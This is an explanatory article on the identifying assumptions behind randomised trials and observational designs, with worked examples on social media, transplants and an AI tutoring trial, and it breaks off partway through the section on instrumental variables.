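# Why randomised trials and observational studies both depend on identifying assumptions

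## Causal effects and what it means to identify one

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if somebody changed something, for example if people with diabetes took one drug instead of another, or if teenagers gave up social media. Researchers call the change the treatment, even outside medicine, and call what they measure afterwards the outcome. They gather data in two main ways. In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns the treatment by chance. In an observational study, people themselves, or their doctors, employers or governments, decide who gets the treatment, and the researcher records what follows. A common rule of thumb is that trials prove causation while observational studies show only correlation.

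No study observes a causal effect directly, because nobody lives through the same months both with and without the treatment. To estimate one, a researcher has to make identifying assumptions, which are claims about the world that the study's own data cannot settle and without which the estimate has no causal meaning. Randomised trials and observational studies both depend on such assumptions, but they differ in which ones they need and in how good the reasons are for believing them. That difference can be very large, and some researchers think it is large enough to justify treating trials as a separate category of evidence.

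### One person, two potential outcomes

Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, begin with a patient called Zeus, who dies five days after a heart transplant. If he would have been alive that day without the transplant, then the transplant caused his death. Another patient, Hera, also receives a new heart and survives. She would have survived without it, so the transplant had no effect on her survival.

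Zeus and Hera each have two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect of the treatment on each person is Y(1) − Y(0). If 1 means death and 0 means survival, the effect on Zeus, who would die with the treatment and survive without it, is 1 − 0 = 1. The effect on Hera, who would survive either way, is 0 − 0 = 0.

The definition is simple, but nobody can measure the effect it defines. Zeus either gets the heart or does not, so only one of his outcomes ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In everyday life, people get round it by making assumptions. Someone who flicks a switch and credits it with turning on the lamp is assuming, Holland argues, that the room would otherwise have stayed as dark as it was a moment earlier. If the lamp had been flickering on and off by itself,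 the conclusion would not be justified. Even that shortcut is missing for a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course, since the child cannot go back and spend the same year on the old one.

Researchers therefore usually settle for an average. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over a stated group of people. With E for "the average of",

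E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

The equation holds because the average of a set of differences equals the difference of the averages. It matters because we no longer need both outcomes for the same person. We can use treated people to learn about the average of Y(1) and untreated people to learn about the average of Y(0).

An average causal effect can hide effects on individuals. Hernán and Robins list both potential outcomes for each of the twenty people in Zeus's extended family, Zeus included. Ten would die if all twenty had transplants, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero, even though the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. Gelman (2026), in *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, complains that statisticians, himself included, stress that they can estimate only an average and then treat it as if it applied to each person. Methods for estimating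 individual effects exist, but they need stronger assumptions, and *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that the ranges they predict for one person are often wide.

Among the same twenty people, observed death rates differ between the treated and the untreated even though the average effect of treatment is zero. A researcher would see only one outcome for each person. In those data, 7 of the 13 people who received hearts died (54%), compared with 3 of the 7 who did not (43%).

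### Estimand, identification, estimation

Finding an average effect involves three separate tasks, and a study can fail at any one of them while doing the others well.

Choosing the estimand means stating the exact quantity to be estimated: which treatment, compared with what, in whom, over what time and on what scale. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, ask researchers to define it without reference to any statistical model. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, compare much medical research to the aliens in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who learn that the answer to the ultimate question is 42 but can't use it because the question was too vague. A study of "the association between treatment and outcome" may report a ratio of 0.73, correct to two decimals,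 that doesn't help a doctor decide what to prescribe.

"The effect of social media on teenagers" is vague in this way. It could mean the effect of stopping entirely or of cutting use by an hour a day, compared with present use. It could be the effect on every teenager or only on the heaviest users, after a week or after three years. It could be the effect when one teenager stops while her friends carry on, or when the whole school stops together. These are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

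Identification means showing that, under stated assumptions, the estimand equals something that could be learned from unlimited data of the given kind. Hernán and Robins say that assumptions identify an effect if only one value of the effect is consistent with both the assumptions and the data. Schuler notes in *Causality and Identification* that identification requires no data, and concludes that there is really no such thing as a "method for causal inference", because only ordinary statistics remains once the assumptions are in place.

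The remaining problem is estimation. A real study has a few hundred or a few million people, and their averages differ by chance from those of the population they came from. Larger samples reduce this error.

*Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025), a guide to studies that use inherited genetic variants to learn about causes, separates the steps by distinguishing three groups. The estimand belongs to a causal population, the data that identification can draw on belong to an observed population, and the researcher has only a sample. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026), a set of test problems for AI models, scores identification and estimation separately because choosing the wrong research design is a very different failure from choosing the right one and making a coding error. The coding error is easy to fix, but good code can't make up for the wrong design.

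### Four assumptions

A is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for those who do not, and Y is the outcome the study records. The most common way to identify an average treatment effect from data uses four assumptions.

No interference means that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people get the treatment. In symbols, Yᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ), where aᵢ is person i's own treatment and a₋ᵢ is everybody else's. Kang (2025), in the lecture notes *Causal Inference*, uses chickenpox as an example where this fails. If John has no vaccine, his risk depends on whether his sister Sally has had hers, so "John's outcome without the vaccine" could refer to two different outcomes. The assumption is easy to believe for a cholesterol drug, since Sally's pills don't affect John's arteries. The epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman has argued that researchers can mostly do without the assumption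 because they can now model such spillovers directly, and Gelman agrees. That seems right, but a model of spillovers requires its own assumptions about who affects whom and how strongly.

Consistency means that the treatment is well defined, so that a treated person's recorded outcome is that person's potential outcome under treatment, and likewise for the untreated. Formally, if A = a, then Y = Y(a). Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, shows how this can fail, using an invented programme of care for pregnant women. The researcher wants to know what the programme does when hospitals run it as designed. If some hospitals skipped parts of it or started late, their death rates result from a different programme with the same name. Kang gives the example of "daily smoker", which covers both one cigarette a day and a full pack. Statisticians often combine consistency and no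 interference as the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.

Exchangeability means that the treated and untreated groups would have had the same average outcomes had they been treated alike:

E[Y(a) | A = 1] = E[Y(a) | A = 0], for a = 0 and for a = 1.

The vertical bar means "among". Exchangeability means that the two groups would have done equally well on average if neither had received the treatment, and equally well if both had. Their actual outcomes will still differ if the treatment works. No data can confirm exchangeability directly, because one side of each equation is an average of outcomes that never happened.

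Positivity means that every kind of person in the study had some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it: 0 < P(A = 1 | L = l) < 1, where P is a probability and l stands for a kind of person. In one of Labrecque's tables, only large specialist hospitals ever adopted the programme, and there it changed nothing. A standard statistical model fitted to all the hospitals would give an estimated effect of zero, which a reader would take to apply to the smaller hospitals too, although the data contain no information about the effect there. Researchers can often check positivity, unlike exchangeability, by looking for treated and untreated people of every kind.

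Labrecque adds the condition that the study measures things correctly. In the invented example, the programme lowers deaths by 0.3 per 1,000 births. If the study records ten of the fifty hospitals in each group as belonging to the other, the apparent reduction falls to 0.18.

### From the observed gap to the effect

A study can show the difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated people. Identifying assumptions justify each step in equating this difference with the average treatment effect.

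1. E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]. This is the observed gap. Positivity ensures that there are people on both sides of it, so that both averages exist.
2. = E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]. Consistency allows this step: what happened to treated people is their Y(1), and what happened to untreated people is their Y(0). No interference is at work here as well, since without it "Y(1)" would not name a single outcome for each person.
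3. = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. This step uses exchangeability. The average of Y(1) over everyone is a blend of its average among the treated and its average among the untreated. If those two are equal, the blend equals both, and the treated can stand in for the whole group. The same reasoning applies to Y(0) and the untreated.
4. = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. This is arithmetic, and the result is the average treatment effect.

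The second line still compares two different sets of people, while the third compares one set of people with itself under two conditions. Only the step between them makes the conclusion causal. Lundberg observes in *Causal Identification* that the proof itself leaves no room for error, because the two quantities are equal if the assumptions hold. Any dispute therefore has to be about the assumptions.

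### A worked example

In a hypothetical large group, half the people are anxious by temperament and half are calm. Social media use raises everyone's score on a numerical distress scale by exactly 1 point.

| | Distress without social media | Distress with social media |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious people | 6 | 7 |
| Calm people | 2 | 3 |

The average treatment effect is 1. Suppose people choose whether to use social media, and anxious people are more drawn to it, so that they make up three quarters of users and one quarter of non-users. Users then average ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 3 = 6, and non-users average ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 2 = 3. The observed gap is 3, three times the true effect.

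The surplus is selection bias: the difference that would have separated the two groups even if nobody had used social media. Without it, users would have averaged ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 2 = 5, against 3 for non-users, a difference of 2. Holland derived the general formula for a treatment that has the same effect on everyone:

observed gap = true effect + {E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]}

or here, 3 = 1 + (5 − 3). (Where the effect varies from person to person, the first term becomes the average effect among the treated.) Of the four assumptions, only exchangeability has failed. Anxiety is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the treatment and the outcome.

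A researcher who had recorded only use and distress could not discover any of this from the data. At least three different worlds would produce exactly the same records:

| What is true | Users, had they not used | Users, observed | Non-users, observed | Non-users, had they used | Average treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use adds 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Use adds 3 on average | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
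| Use adds nothing | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The observed columns are identical in every row. Exchangeability holds only in the row where use adds 3, so assuming exchangeability means choosing that row. The assumption identifies an effect in the sense that only one number then fits the data, but that number is wrong for this group.

A larger sample would not remove the bias. If the researcher samples 100 users and 100 non-users, the usual 95% margin of error gives a range of about 2.5 to 3.5 for the gap. With 10,000 of each, the range narrows to between 2.95 and 3.05, and with a million of each, it is within a hundredth of a point of 3. The bias is 2 at every sample size, so as the sample grows, the evidence against the true effect gets stronger.

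To remove the extra 2, the researcher has to change the comparison. If a coin flip had decided who used social media, about half of each group would have been anxious, and users would have averaged 5 against 4 for non-users. A researcher who knew who was anxious could also compare anxious users with anxious non-users, 7 against 6, and calm users with calm non-users, 3 against 2. Both comparisons give the correct answer of 1, provided that nothing besides anxiety set users and non-users apart.

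## What random assignment guarantees and what a trial still assumes

To compare anxious social media users with anxious non-users, a researcher has to know that temperament matters and have recorded it. A researcher who assigns social media use by coin flip doesn't need to do either, because random assignment balances the groups on average across possible assignments, even for causes of distress that nobody has thought of. The groups in a particular trial can still differ by chance. Random assignment also balances them only at the moment of assignment, so a trial depends on further assumptions about what happens afterwards.

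### Why chance makes the groups exchangeable

Suppose N people join a trial and the researcher draws m of them at random for treatment, with every possible group of m equally likely. The proof treats each person's potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0), as fixed numbers, and only the draw is random, as *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) emphasises.

1. The average outcome in the treated arm is the sum of Yᵢ(1) over the people in that arm, divided by m.
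2. The draw gives each person the same chance, m/N, of a place in the treated arm. Averaged over all possible draws, person i therefore adds (m/N) × Yᵢ(1)/m = Yᵢ(1)/N to the figure in step 1.
3. Adding this up over all N people gives the average of Y(1) in the whole group.
4. The same reasoning applied to the untreated arm gives the average of Y(0). The difference between the arms therefore averages out at E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], the average treatment effect.

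Statisticians call an estimate with this property unbiased. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) credits the theorem to Jerzy Neyman, who proved it in 1923. According to *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (2024), it also holds when each person gets a separate coin flip, as long as the flips don't put everybody in the same arm.

Step 2 relies on the random draw, which gives everyone the same chance of being assigned to use social media. In the earlier example, where people chose for themselves, an anxious person had a three-in-four chance of using it and a calm person had a one-in-four chance, so the users' average gave too much weight to anxious people's outcomes. Genes, upbringing and last night's sleep may all affect a person's potential outcomes, but they don't affect the draw, so the researcher doesn't have to list them.

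Random assignment therefore guarantees exchangeability and positivity by design, as Schomaker (2020) explains in *Regression and Causality*. The proof also assumes consistency and the absence of interference, which random assignment does not guarantee.

### One trial can still be lopsided

Suppose 20 people join the social media trial, 10 anxious and 10 calm, and the researcher draws 10 at random to use social media. As before, using it adds exactly 1 point to each person's distress.

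| Anxious people among the 10 users | Chance of such a draw | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 1.2% | −1.4 or lower |
| 3 | 7.8% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 23.9% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 23.9% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 7.8% | 2.6 |
| 8 or more | 1.2% | 3.4 or higher |

The estimates average exactly 1 over all draws, as the proof shows, but only about a third of draws give an estimate of exactly 1. With seven anxious users and three anxious non-users, users average (7 × 7 + 3 × 3)/10 = 5.8 and non-users average (3 × 6 + 7 × 2)/10 = 3.2, so the estimate is 2.6. About 9% of draws have at least seven anxious users.

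The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright built a well-known critique of trials on this point. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, split the difference between the arms as follows:

difference in means = average effect among the treated + net imbalance of other causes

In the seven-to-three draw, the observed difference of 2.6 is the treatment effect of 1 plus an imbalance of 1.6. Holland's formula for selection bias has the same form, but the imbalance behaves differently when researchers repeat the study. It is near 2 every time if people choose their own treatment, whereas under random assignment it is 1.6 in one trial and −1.6 in another, and averages zero. Researchers who run a single trial can't observe which value they got.

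Deaton and Cartwright criticise a manual on impact evaluation from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank for telling readers that randomisation has "eliminated all observed and unobserved factors" that might explain the result. That would be true only if every trial were perfectly balanced. Randomisation makes the estimate unbiased, but an unbiased method can still give answers that are far too high half the time and far too low the other half.

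Saint-Mont (2015), in *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does*, calculated how often random assignment balances a trait that half the population has. With 10 people in each arm, the number with the trait differs by two or fewer only 74% of the time. If ten unrelated traits matter, the arms are that close on all ten less than 5% of the time. With 50 people in each arm and a proportionate allowance of ten, the arms are close enough on all ten traits about 70% of the time. He also cites the smallest possible trial, devised by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, in which a coin decides which of two patients gets the treatment. However the coin lands, the effect of the treatment is mixed up with the difference between the two patients.

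### Why valid inference does not need balance

Many researchers conclude that an unbalanced trial is invalid. *Pairwise Sequential Randomization and Its Properties* (2016) calculates that with ten independent characteristics there is a 40% chance of a statistically significant difference between the arms in at least one, and warns that imbalance can undermine the later analysis. The philosopher John Worrall argued that, since there are indefinitely many possible confounders, the chance that at least one is unbalanced might be high.

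Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, replied that valid inference does not require balance, because the usual margin of error around a trial's estimate already allows for imbalance. Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, adds that only the combined effect of the confounders on the outcome matters, not their number. The causes that make the two arms differ also make people within each arm differ, so a researcher can use the spread of outcomes within the arms to work out how far apart chance alone could have put the arms.

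In the seven-to-three draw, for example, seven of the ten users score 7 and three score 3, while three of the non-users score 6 and seven score 2. The standard formula gives a standard error of 0.86 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 4.4. The estimate of 2.6 is badly wrong, but the interval still contains the true effect, 1. Intervals calculated this way contain the true effect in about 98% of all possible draws, and calculating them requires no knowledge of anxiety. When people chose for themselves, the interval excluded the true effect.

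Senn also illustrates the allowance for imbalance with a real trial. Twenty-nine patients with enuresis (bed-wetting) took a drug for one fortnight and a placebo for another, and had on average 2.17 more dry nights on the drug. Comparing each patient's two results gives a 95% interval of 0.91 to 3.43, while treating the results as if they came from different patients gives 0.24 to 4.10. The second interval is wider because it allows for differences between patients, which this design had removed. So a researcher who knew that every hidden cause was balanced could not use the usual calculation, because its margin of error would be too wide. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) warns that the margin of error is also too wide when a trial forces the arms to match on some characteristic and the analysis ignores this.

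The defence covers only causes that nobody has recorded. Senn illustrates this with two dice. The chance that they total 10 is 1 in 12, but once someone has seen the first die, the chance is 0 if it shows 1, 2 or 3, and 1 in 6 if it shows 4, 5 or 6. The original 1 in 12 is correct as an average over all first rolls but wrong for the roll that was seen. Likewise, a researcher who has recorded temperament and sees a seven-to-three split shouldn't report 2.6 on the grounds that the draw was fair. Comparing people of the same temperament gives 1. Better still, the researcher could have drawn five of the ten anxious people and five of the ten calm ones, which would have given 1 every time.

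Deaton and Cartwright accept Senn's point about inference, citing him, and say that the virtue of randomisation lies in getting the standard error right. They disagree with defenders of trials partly because they trust published standard errors less, and also because they think trials deserve no special status. They simulated trials in which the treatment had very large effects on a few people, as might happen with health spending or small business loans, and the average effect in the population was zero. The usual test, which should wrongly find an effect 5% of the time, did so 14% of the time with 25 people in each arm and 6% of the time with 500.

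The economist Alwyn Young reanalysed 53 papers that reported randomised trials in economics journals. He used a method of Fisher's, which works out what estimates the random assignment could have produced if the treatment had no effect on anyone. Between 30% and 40% of the individual effects that the papers had called significant no longer were. This is serious evidence against common practice, but not against random assignment, which made Young's check possible. Fisher's method is limited because it tests the claim that the treatment affects nobody, which is narrower than the claim that its average effect is zero.

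### People who leave the trial

Random assignment makes the two arms comparable as drawn, but an analyst loses that protection by excluding people because of something that happened later. Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating Questions to Estimands in Randomized Clinical Trials with Intercurrent Events*, discuss a trial of finasteride, a drug that reduced the rate of prostate cancer. Among the men who developed cancer anyway, those on finasteride had more aggressive tumours on average. The drug could have produced this difference without making any tumour worse, by preventing mild cancers and leaving aggressive ones unchanged.

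Dropout causes the same problem. Suppose a trial asks 100 teenagers to give up social media and leaves 100 others to carry on. At the end, the researcher reaches all 100 controls, of whom 40 are depressed, but only 80 of the treated group, of whom 30 are depressed. Comparing the people reached gives 37.5% against 40%, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. But if none of the missing 20 is depressed, the rate in the treated group is 30% and the effect is −10 points. If all of them are, the rate is 50% and the effect is +10 points. The data are compatible with anything in between. Recruiting 10,000 people to each arm would not narrow this range if a fifth of the treated group still dropped out, because the width of the range depends on the share of people missing. To report an effect of −2.5 points, the researcher has to assume that the teenagers who left were depressed at the same rate as those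 who stayed, which random assignment does not guarantee.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutoring platform that helps students in English schools prepare for GCSE science exams. Medly's maker paid for the evaluation. The trial randomly assigned students either to do a weekly half-hour activity on Medly for four weeks or to spend the same time revising with any other materials they liked. On a 35-mark test, the Medly group scored 2.56 marks higher, or 0.33 of a standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.48.

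However, only 644 of the 929 students who took the first test took the second. The loss of 30.7% was higher among controls (33.2%) than in the Medly group (27.7%). If every missing Medly student would have scored zero and every missing control full marks, the true effect would be about −9 marks. In the opposite case, it would be about +12.

Neither extreme is plausible, so it is more useful to calculate how different the missing students would have to be to eliminate the benefit. Compared with the students who stayed in their own group, the missing Medly students would have to be about 4 marks weaker and the missing controls about 4 marks stronger. That is more than half a standard deviation in each direction. At the lower end of the interval, a little over 2 marks each way would be enough. This could happen if struggling students gave up on Medly while able controls saw no point in a second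 test. If weaker students were more likely to miss the test in both arms, the estimate would hardly move. Some benefit therefore looks likely, but the paper's margin of error accounts only for chance, not for the missing students.

### People who ignore their assignment

Participants can also stay in a trial but not do what the researcher assigned. Suppose a trial offers a training course to half its participants. Of those offered it, 60% take the course, and 10% of the others find it on their own. The group offered the course scores 0.2 points higher on average.

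The 0.2 is the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being assigned to the treatment. It compares the arms as randomised, so it keeps the guarantee that random assignment provides. It may also be the right estimand for an employer who can offer a course but can't make people attend. It is not the effect of taking the course, because 40% of those offered a place never took it.

Comparing the people who took the course with those who didn't would bring back the problem that random assignment had solved. Deaton and Cartwright note that people tend to refuse a treatment when they expect to gain little from it. In the tutoring trial, the estimated benefit grew when the analysis included only students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions on Medly. Harrison and colleagues do not interpret this as a causal effect, because the students who answer the most questions may also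 be the most motivated.

A better method starts from the fact that there are only four ways to respond to an offer.

| Type of person | With an offer | Without an offer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Takes the course | Takes the course | 10% |
| Never-taker | Doesn't | Doesn't | 40% |
| Complier | Takes the course | Doesn't | 50% |
| Defier | Doesn't | Takes the course | 0%, by assumption |

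Random assignment spreads the types evenly between the arms, on average. The offer doesn't change what always-takers and never-takers do, so if it works only by changing who takes the course, it can't change their scores. The whole difference of 0.2 then comes from the compliers, who make up half the group:

0.2 = 0.5 × complier effect, so the complier effect is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

Here 0.5 is the gap in uptake between the arms, 60% minus 10%. The result, also called the local average treatment effect, depends on two assumptions that randomisation does not guarantee. One is that the offer affects scores only by changing whether people take the course. If the offer itself encouraged everybody and raised their scores by 0.1, the course would account for only the remaining 0.1 of the difference between the arms, and its effect on compliers would be 0.2, half the calculated figure.

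The other assumption is that there are no defiers. Suppose instead that 60% of people are compliers who gain 0.5 from the course, 10% are defiers who gain 1.0, and the rest never take it. Uptake is again 60% and 10%, and the offer again raises the average by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.2. The formula still gives 0.4, which is smaller than the effect on either group.

Even when both assumptions hold, nobody can tell exactly who the compliers are, because someone who is offered the course and takes it could be a complier or an always-taker. Stensrud and Dukes criticise estimands for hidden groups like this, which are defined by what the same person would do under two different assignments. They recommend estimating effects in groups that a decision-maker can recognise. Their criticism is fair when a doctor has to decide how to treat a particular patient. The complier effect is more useful for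 judging whether a treatment works at all in a trial where many people ignored their assignment.

### Measurement, versions and classmates

A trial also has to measure both arms in the same way. If the social media users in the example have heard that social media is bad for them, and report half a point more distress than they feel, the estimate will average 1.5 instead of 1, however many people take part. Researchers try to prevent this by blinding, which means keeping participants and assessors from knowing who got which treatment. Random assignment helps, because nobody can guess a random sequence, but many treatments are easy to recognise. In a large trial of hormone therapy that Deaton and Cartwright mention, side effects broke the blinding for nearly half the women on hormones and only a small percentage of those on placebo. A teenager who has deleted her apps for a trial knows which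 treatment she got. In the Medly trial, software marked the tests, and the students' own teachers checked the marks and could change them. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that this is no substitute for independent markers who don't know which arm each student was in.

Consistency requires one well-defined treatment and a well-defined alternative. Teachers returned a survey on how things had gone for only six of the 39 trials. In two of these the teacher had set Medly as homework, and in four the students had used it in lessons. Some control students were revising with other digital platforms, such as BBC Bitesize. The trial therefore estimated the benefit of Medly, as these schools happened to use it, over a mixture of other methods. The product is also changing. Harrison and colleagues call this "intervention drift" and warn that by the time a trial's results come out, schools may no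 longer be able to buy the version tested. They propose repeating small trials as the software develops, which would at least show whether the effect persists after an update.

The Medly trial randomised individual students, so some controls may have had classmates in the other arm. Medly blocked controls from the relevant material, but a classmate could still have explained electrolysis to them. If that happened, the controls did better than they would have in a school without Medly, and the estimate understates what the platform adds.

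### From volunteers to everyone else

Even if all of these assumptions hold, the trial estimates the average effect among its participants, who are usually self-selected. Senn notes that researchers control precisely how treatments are allocated, but hardly control the many unknown factors that lead patients to be offered a place in a trial and accept it. Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023) make the same distinction between random assignment and random sampling in *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*. Surveys use random sampling to represent a population, whereas clinical trials enrol a convenience sample of whichever eligible patients come to the clinic.

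Senn lists five questions a trial might answer, from whether the treatment had any effect in the trial to what it will do when doctors use it more widely. He says statistical calculations can answer the last one only under strong assumptions that are plausibly false. He adds that the uncertainty about the average effect within the trial grossly understates the uncertainty about the effect outside it.

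Suppose that social media adds 2 points of distress for anxious people and none for calm people, and that half the population is anxious. The average effect in the population is 1 point. Suppose also that anxious people worry more about their phones, so they volunteer more readily and make up 80% of the trial. The trial will then estimate an effect of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 points on average, which is correct for the participants but 60% too high for the population.

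A researcher who has recorded temperament can estimate the effect separately for anxious and calm volunteers, weight the two results by their shares of the population, and recover 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. This works only if anxious volunteers respond to social media as anxious people who stayed at home would, and likewise for calm people. This assumption, called transportability, is a kind of exchangeability between people inside and outside the trial. Random assignment gives no reason to believe it, because the volunteers were not chosen at random.

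Msaouel and colleagues argue that a comparison between treatments is more likely to hold in other populations than the results of one arm alone. The median survival time in one arm of a cancer trial depends heavily on which patients enrolled, while the difference a drug makes may be similar elsewhere. This assumption is often reasonable for a drug whose biology is well understood. It is harder to defend when the treatment is a month without social media and the heaviest users decline to take part, because the trial then has no results from people like them for the researcher to reweight.

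## Observational designs and the assumption behind each

Most people choose whether to use social media, and telephone companies choose where to install fast internet. Without randomisation, a researcher studying the effects has to find another way to get comparable groups. Economists have a few standard designs for this. Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, includes adjustment for confounders, difference-in-differences, instrumental variables and regression discontinuity among them. Each relies on a different assumption, and each may give the effect for a different group of people. Like trials, they also need consistency and, in their usual form, no interference.

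### Adjusting for confounders

Adjustment compares treated and untreated people who have the same recorded characteristics, then averages the results over everyone. The estimand is usually the average treatment effect. With L for the recorded characteristics, the identifying assumption is that exchangeability holds among people of each kind:

Adjusting for measured covariates L assumes that treated and untreated people with the same value of L would have the same average outcome if all of them were treated, and the same average outcome if none were. Formally, E[Y(a) | A = 1, L = l] = E[Y(a) | A = 0, L = l], for a = 0 and a = 1, and for every l.

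Researchers also call this assumption "no unmeasured confounding", because it normally requires L to cover every confounder. Grigoryan (2026), in *Identification*, derives the effect from this assumption in three steps.

1. E[Y(1)] = Σ E[Y(1) | L = l] × P(L = l). The average over everyone is the average for each kind of person, weighted by how common that kind is.
2. = Σ E[Y(1) | A = 1, L = l] × P(L = l). By the assumption, treated people of each kind can stand in for everyone of that kind. Positivity ensures that there are some.
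3. = Σ E[Y | A = 1, L = l] × P(L = l). Consistency allows this step, and the result contains only quantities that a researcher can observe.

The same steps give E[Y(0)] from the untreated. In the anxious-and-calm example, half the people are anxious, so the adjusted average is ½ × 7 + ½ × 3 = 5 for users and ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 for non-users. The difference, 1, is the true effect.

A real study may record dozens of characteristics, so hardly any two people match on all of them. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that comparing people with the same propensity score is enough. The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. In the example, it is ¾ for anxious people and ¼ for calm people. A researcher can also weight each user by 1/score. Among 80 people, the 30 anxious users get a weight of 4/3 each and the 10 calm users get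 a weight of 4 each. Each group then has a total weight of 40, and the users' average is again 5.

Grigoryan tested adjustment on 5,000 simulated people. The true effect was 3.00, the raw gap was 5.41 and the adjusted estimate was 3.01. But unlike someone who writes a simulation, a researcher studying real teenagers doesn't know which characteristics affect the treatment.

Suppose the survey recorded age and sex, neither of which is related to anxiety, but not temperament. The gap between users and non-users is then 3 for both sexes and at every age, so the adjusted estimate is 3 and nothing in the data looks wrong. The propensity score doesn't help, because it balances only the variables the researcher recorded.

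Adjusting for a poor measure of anxiety is only a little better than not adjusting for anxiety at all. If a questionnaire correctly classifies 80% of anxious people and 80% of calm people, adjusting for its result gives an estimate of 2.4. Among people classified as calm, 43% of users and 8% of non-users are actually anxious, so the groups still differ.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time instead of levels. According to *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026), it has become the most widely used design for observational data in economics. For example, a survey might measure average distress in two groups of towns, before and after fast internet arrives in only one group.

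| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns that got fast internet | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Comparison towns | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The design estimates the average effect among the treated, which here means the towns that got fast internet. It does not estimate the effect that fast internet would have in the comparison towns.

With Y₁ for the outcome before and Y₂ for the outcome after, the identifying assumption is parallel trends:

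E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 1] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 0].

The comparison assumes that, without the internet, both groups of towns would have changed by the same amount on average. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, also assume consistency and "no anticipation", which means that the internet didn't affect towns before it arrived. Their derivation starts from the effect among the treated, E[Y₂(1) − Y₂(0) | A = 1].

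1. Subtracting Y₁(0) from both terms leaves the difference unchanged: E[Y₂(1) − Y₁(0) | A = 1] − E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 1].
2. The second term is how much the treated towns would have changed without the internet, which nobody saw. Parallel trends allows the researcher to replace it with the change in the comparison towns, E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | A = 0].
3. Consistency and no anticipation turn what remains into observed outcomes: E[Y₂ − Y₁ | A = 1] − E[Y₂ − Y₁ | A = 0] = 2 − 1 = 1.

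Put another way, the towns with internet would have gone from 4 to 5 without it, and they actually reached 6.

The two groups of towns already differed by 1 point at the start, but the design does not require the groups to start out equal. *A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) restates parallel trends as the assumption that the gap due to confounding is the same size before and after. A town's climate or long-standing poverty may not bias the estimate, because it can raise distress by the same amount in both surveys and cancel out.

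But "the same amount" depends on the scale. Distress in the comparison towns rose by 1 point, which is also a rise of a third. If distress in the other towns would also have risen by a third, it would have reached 4 × 4/3 = 5.33, and the effect of the internet is 0.67. Renson and Westreich point out that there is usually no logical reason to prefer one scale, and that if trends are parallel on one scale, they are usually not parallel on another.

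The assumption can easily fail when companies choose where to build, because they tend to start where they expect customers, such as in growing towns. If growth was raising rents and crowding schools, distress in those towns might have risen from 4 to 6 anyway, and the internet would have had no effect. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* describes a weaker version of the assumption, in which trends need to be parallel only among towns with the same recorded characteristics, such as their earlier rate of growth. That helps if the researcher recorded the right characteristics. Similar trends in earlier years make the assumption more plausible, but they don't show that the trends would have stayed similar after the internet came.

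Renson and Westreich object to calling difference-in-differences "quasi-experimental", a label that makes readers trust a study more. A lottery deserves the label because hardly anyone doubts that winners and losers would otherwise have fared alike. The parallel trends assumption does not concern how one group came to be treated and the other did not. If the treatment were as good as random, the researcher could just compare outcomes afterwards. But in the physician John Snow's study of cholera and water supplies in the 1850s, a famous early example of the design, death rates before the change were already 14 per 1,000 in one group and 8 in the other. Renson and Westreich are right about the label, but difference-in-differences still improves on a plain comparison when most of the confounders are stable over time.

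### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that shifts people towards or away from a treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. In the earlier example, the random offer of a training course was an instrument. Outside a trial, the researcher has to find one that already exists.

The design compares people with different values of the instrument, Z, whether or not they took the treatment. Its estimand is the complier effect, and it needs four things to be true:

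- The instrument shifts the treatment: E[A | Z = 1] ≠ E[A | Z = 0].
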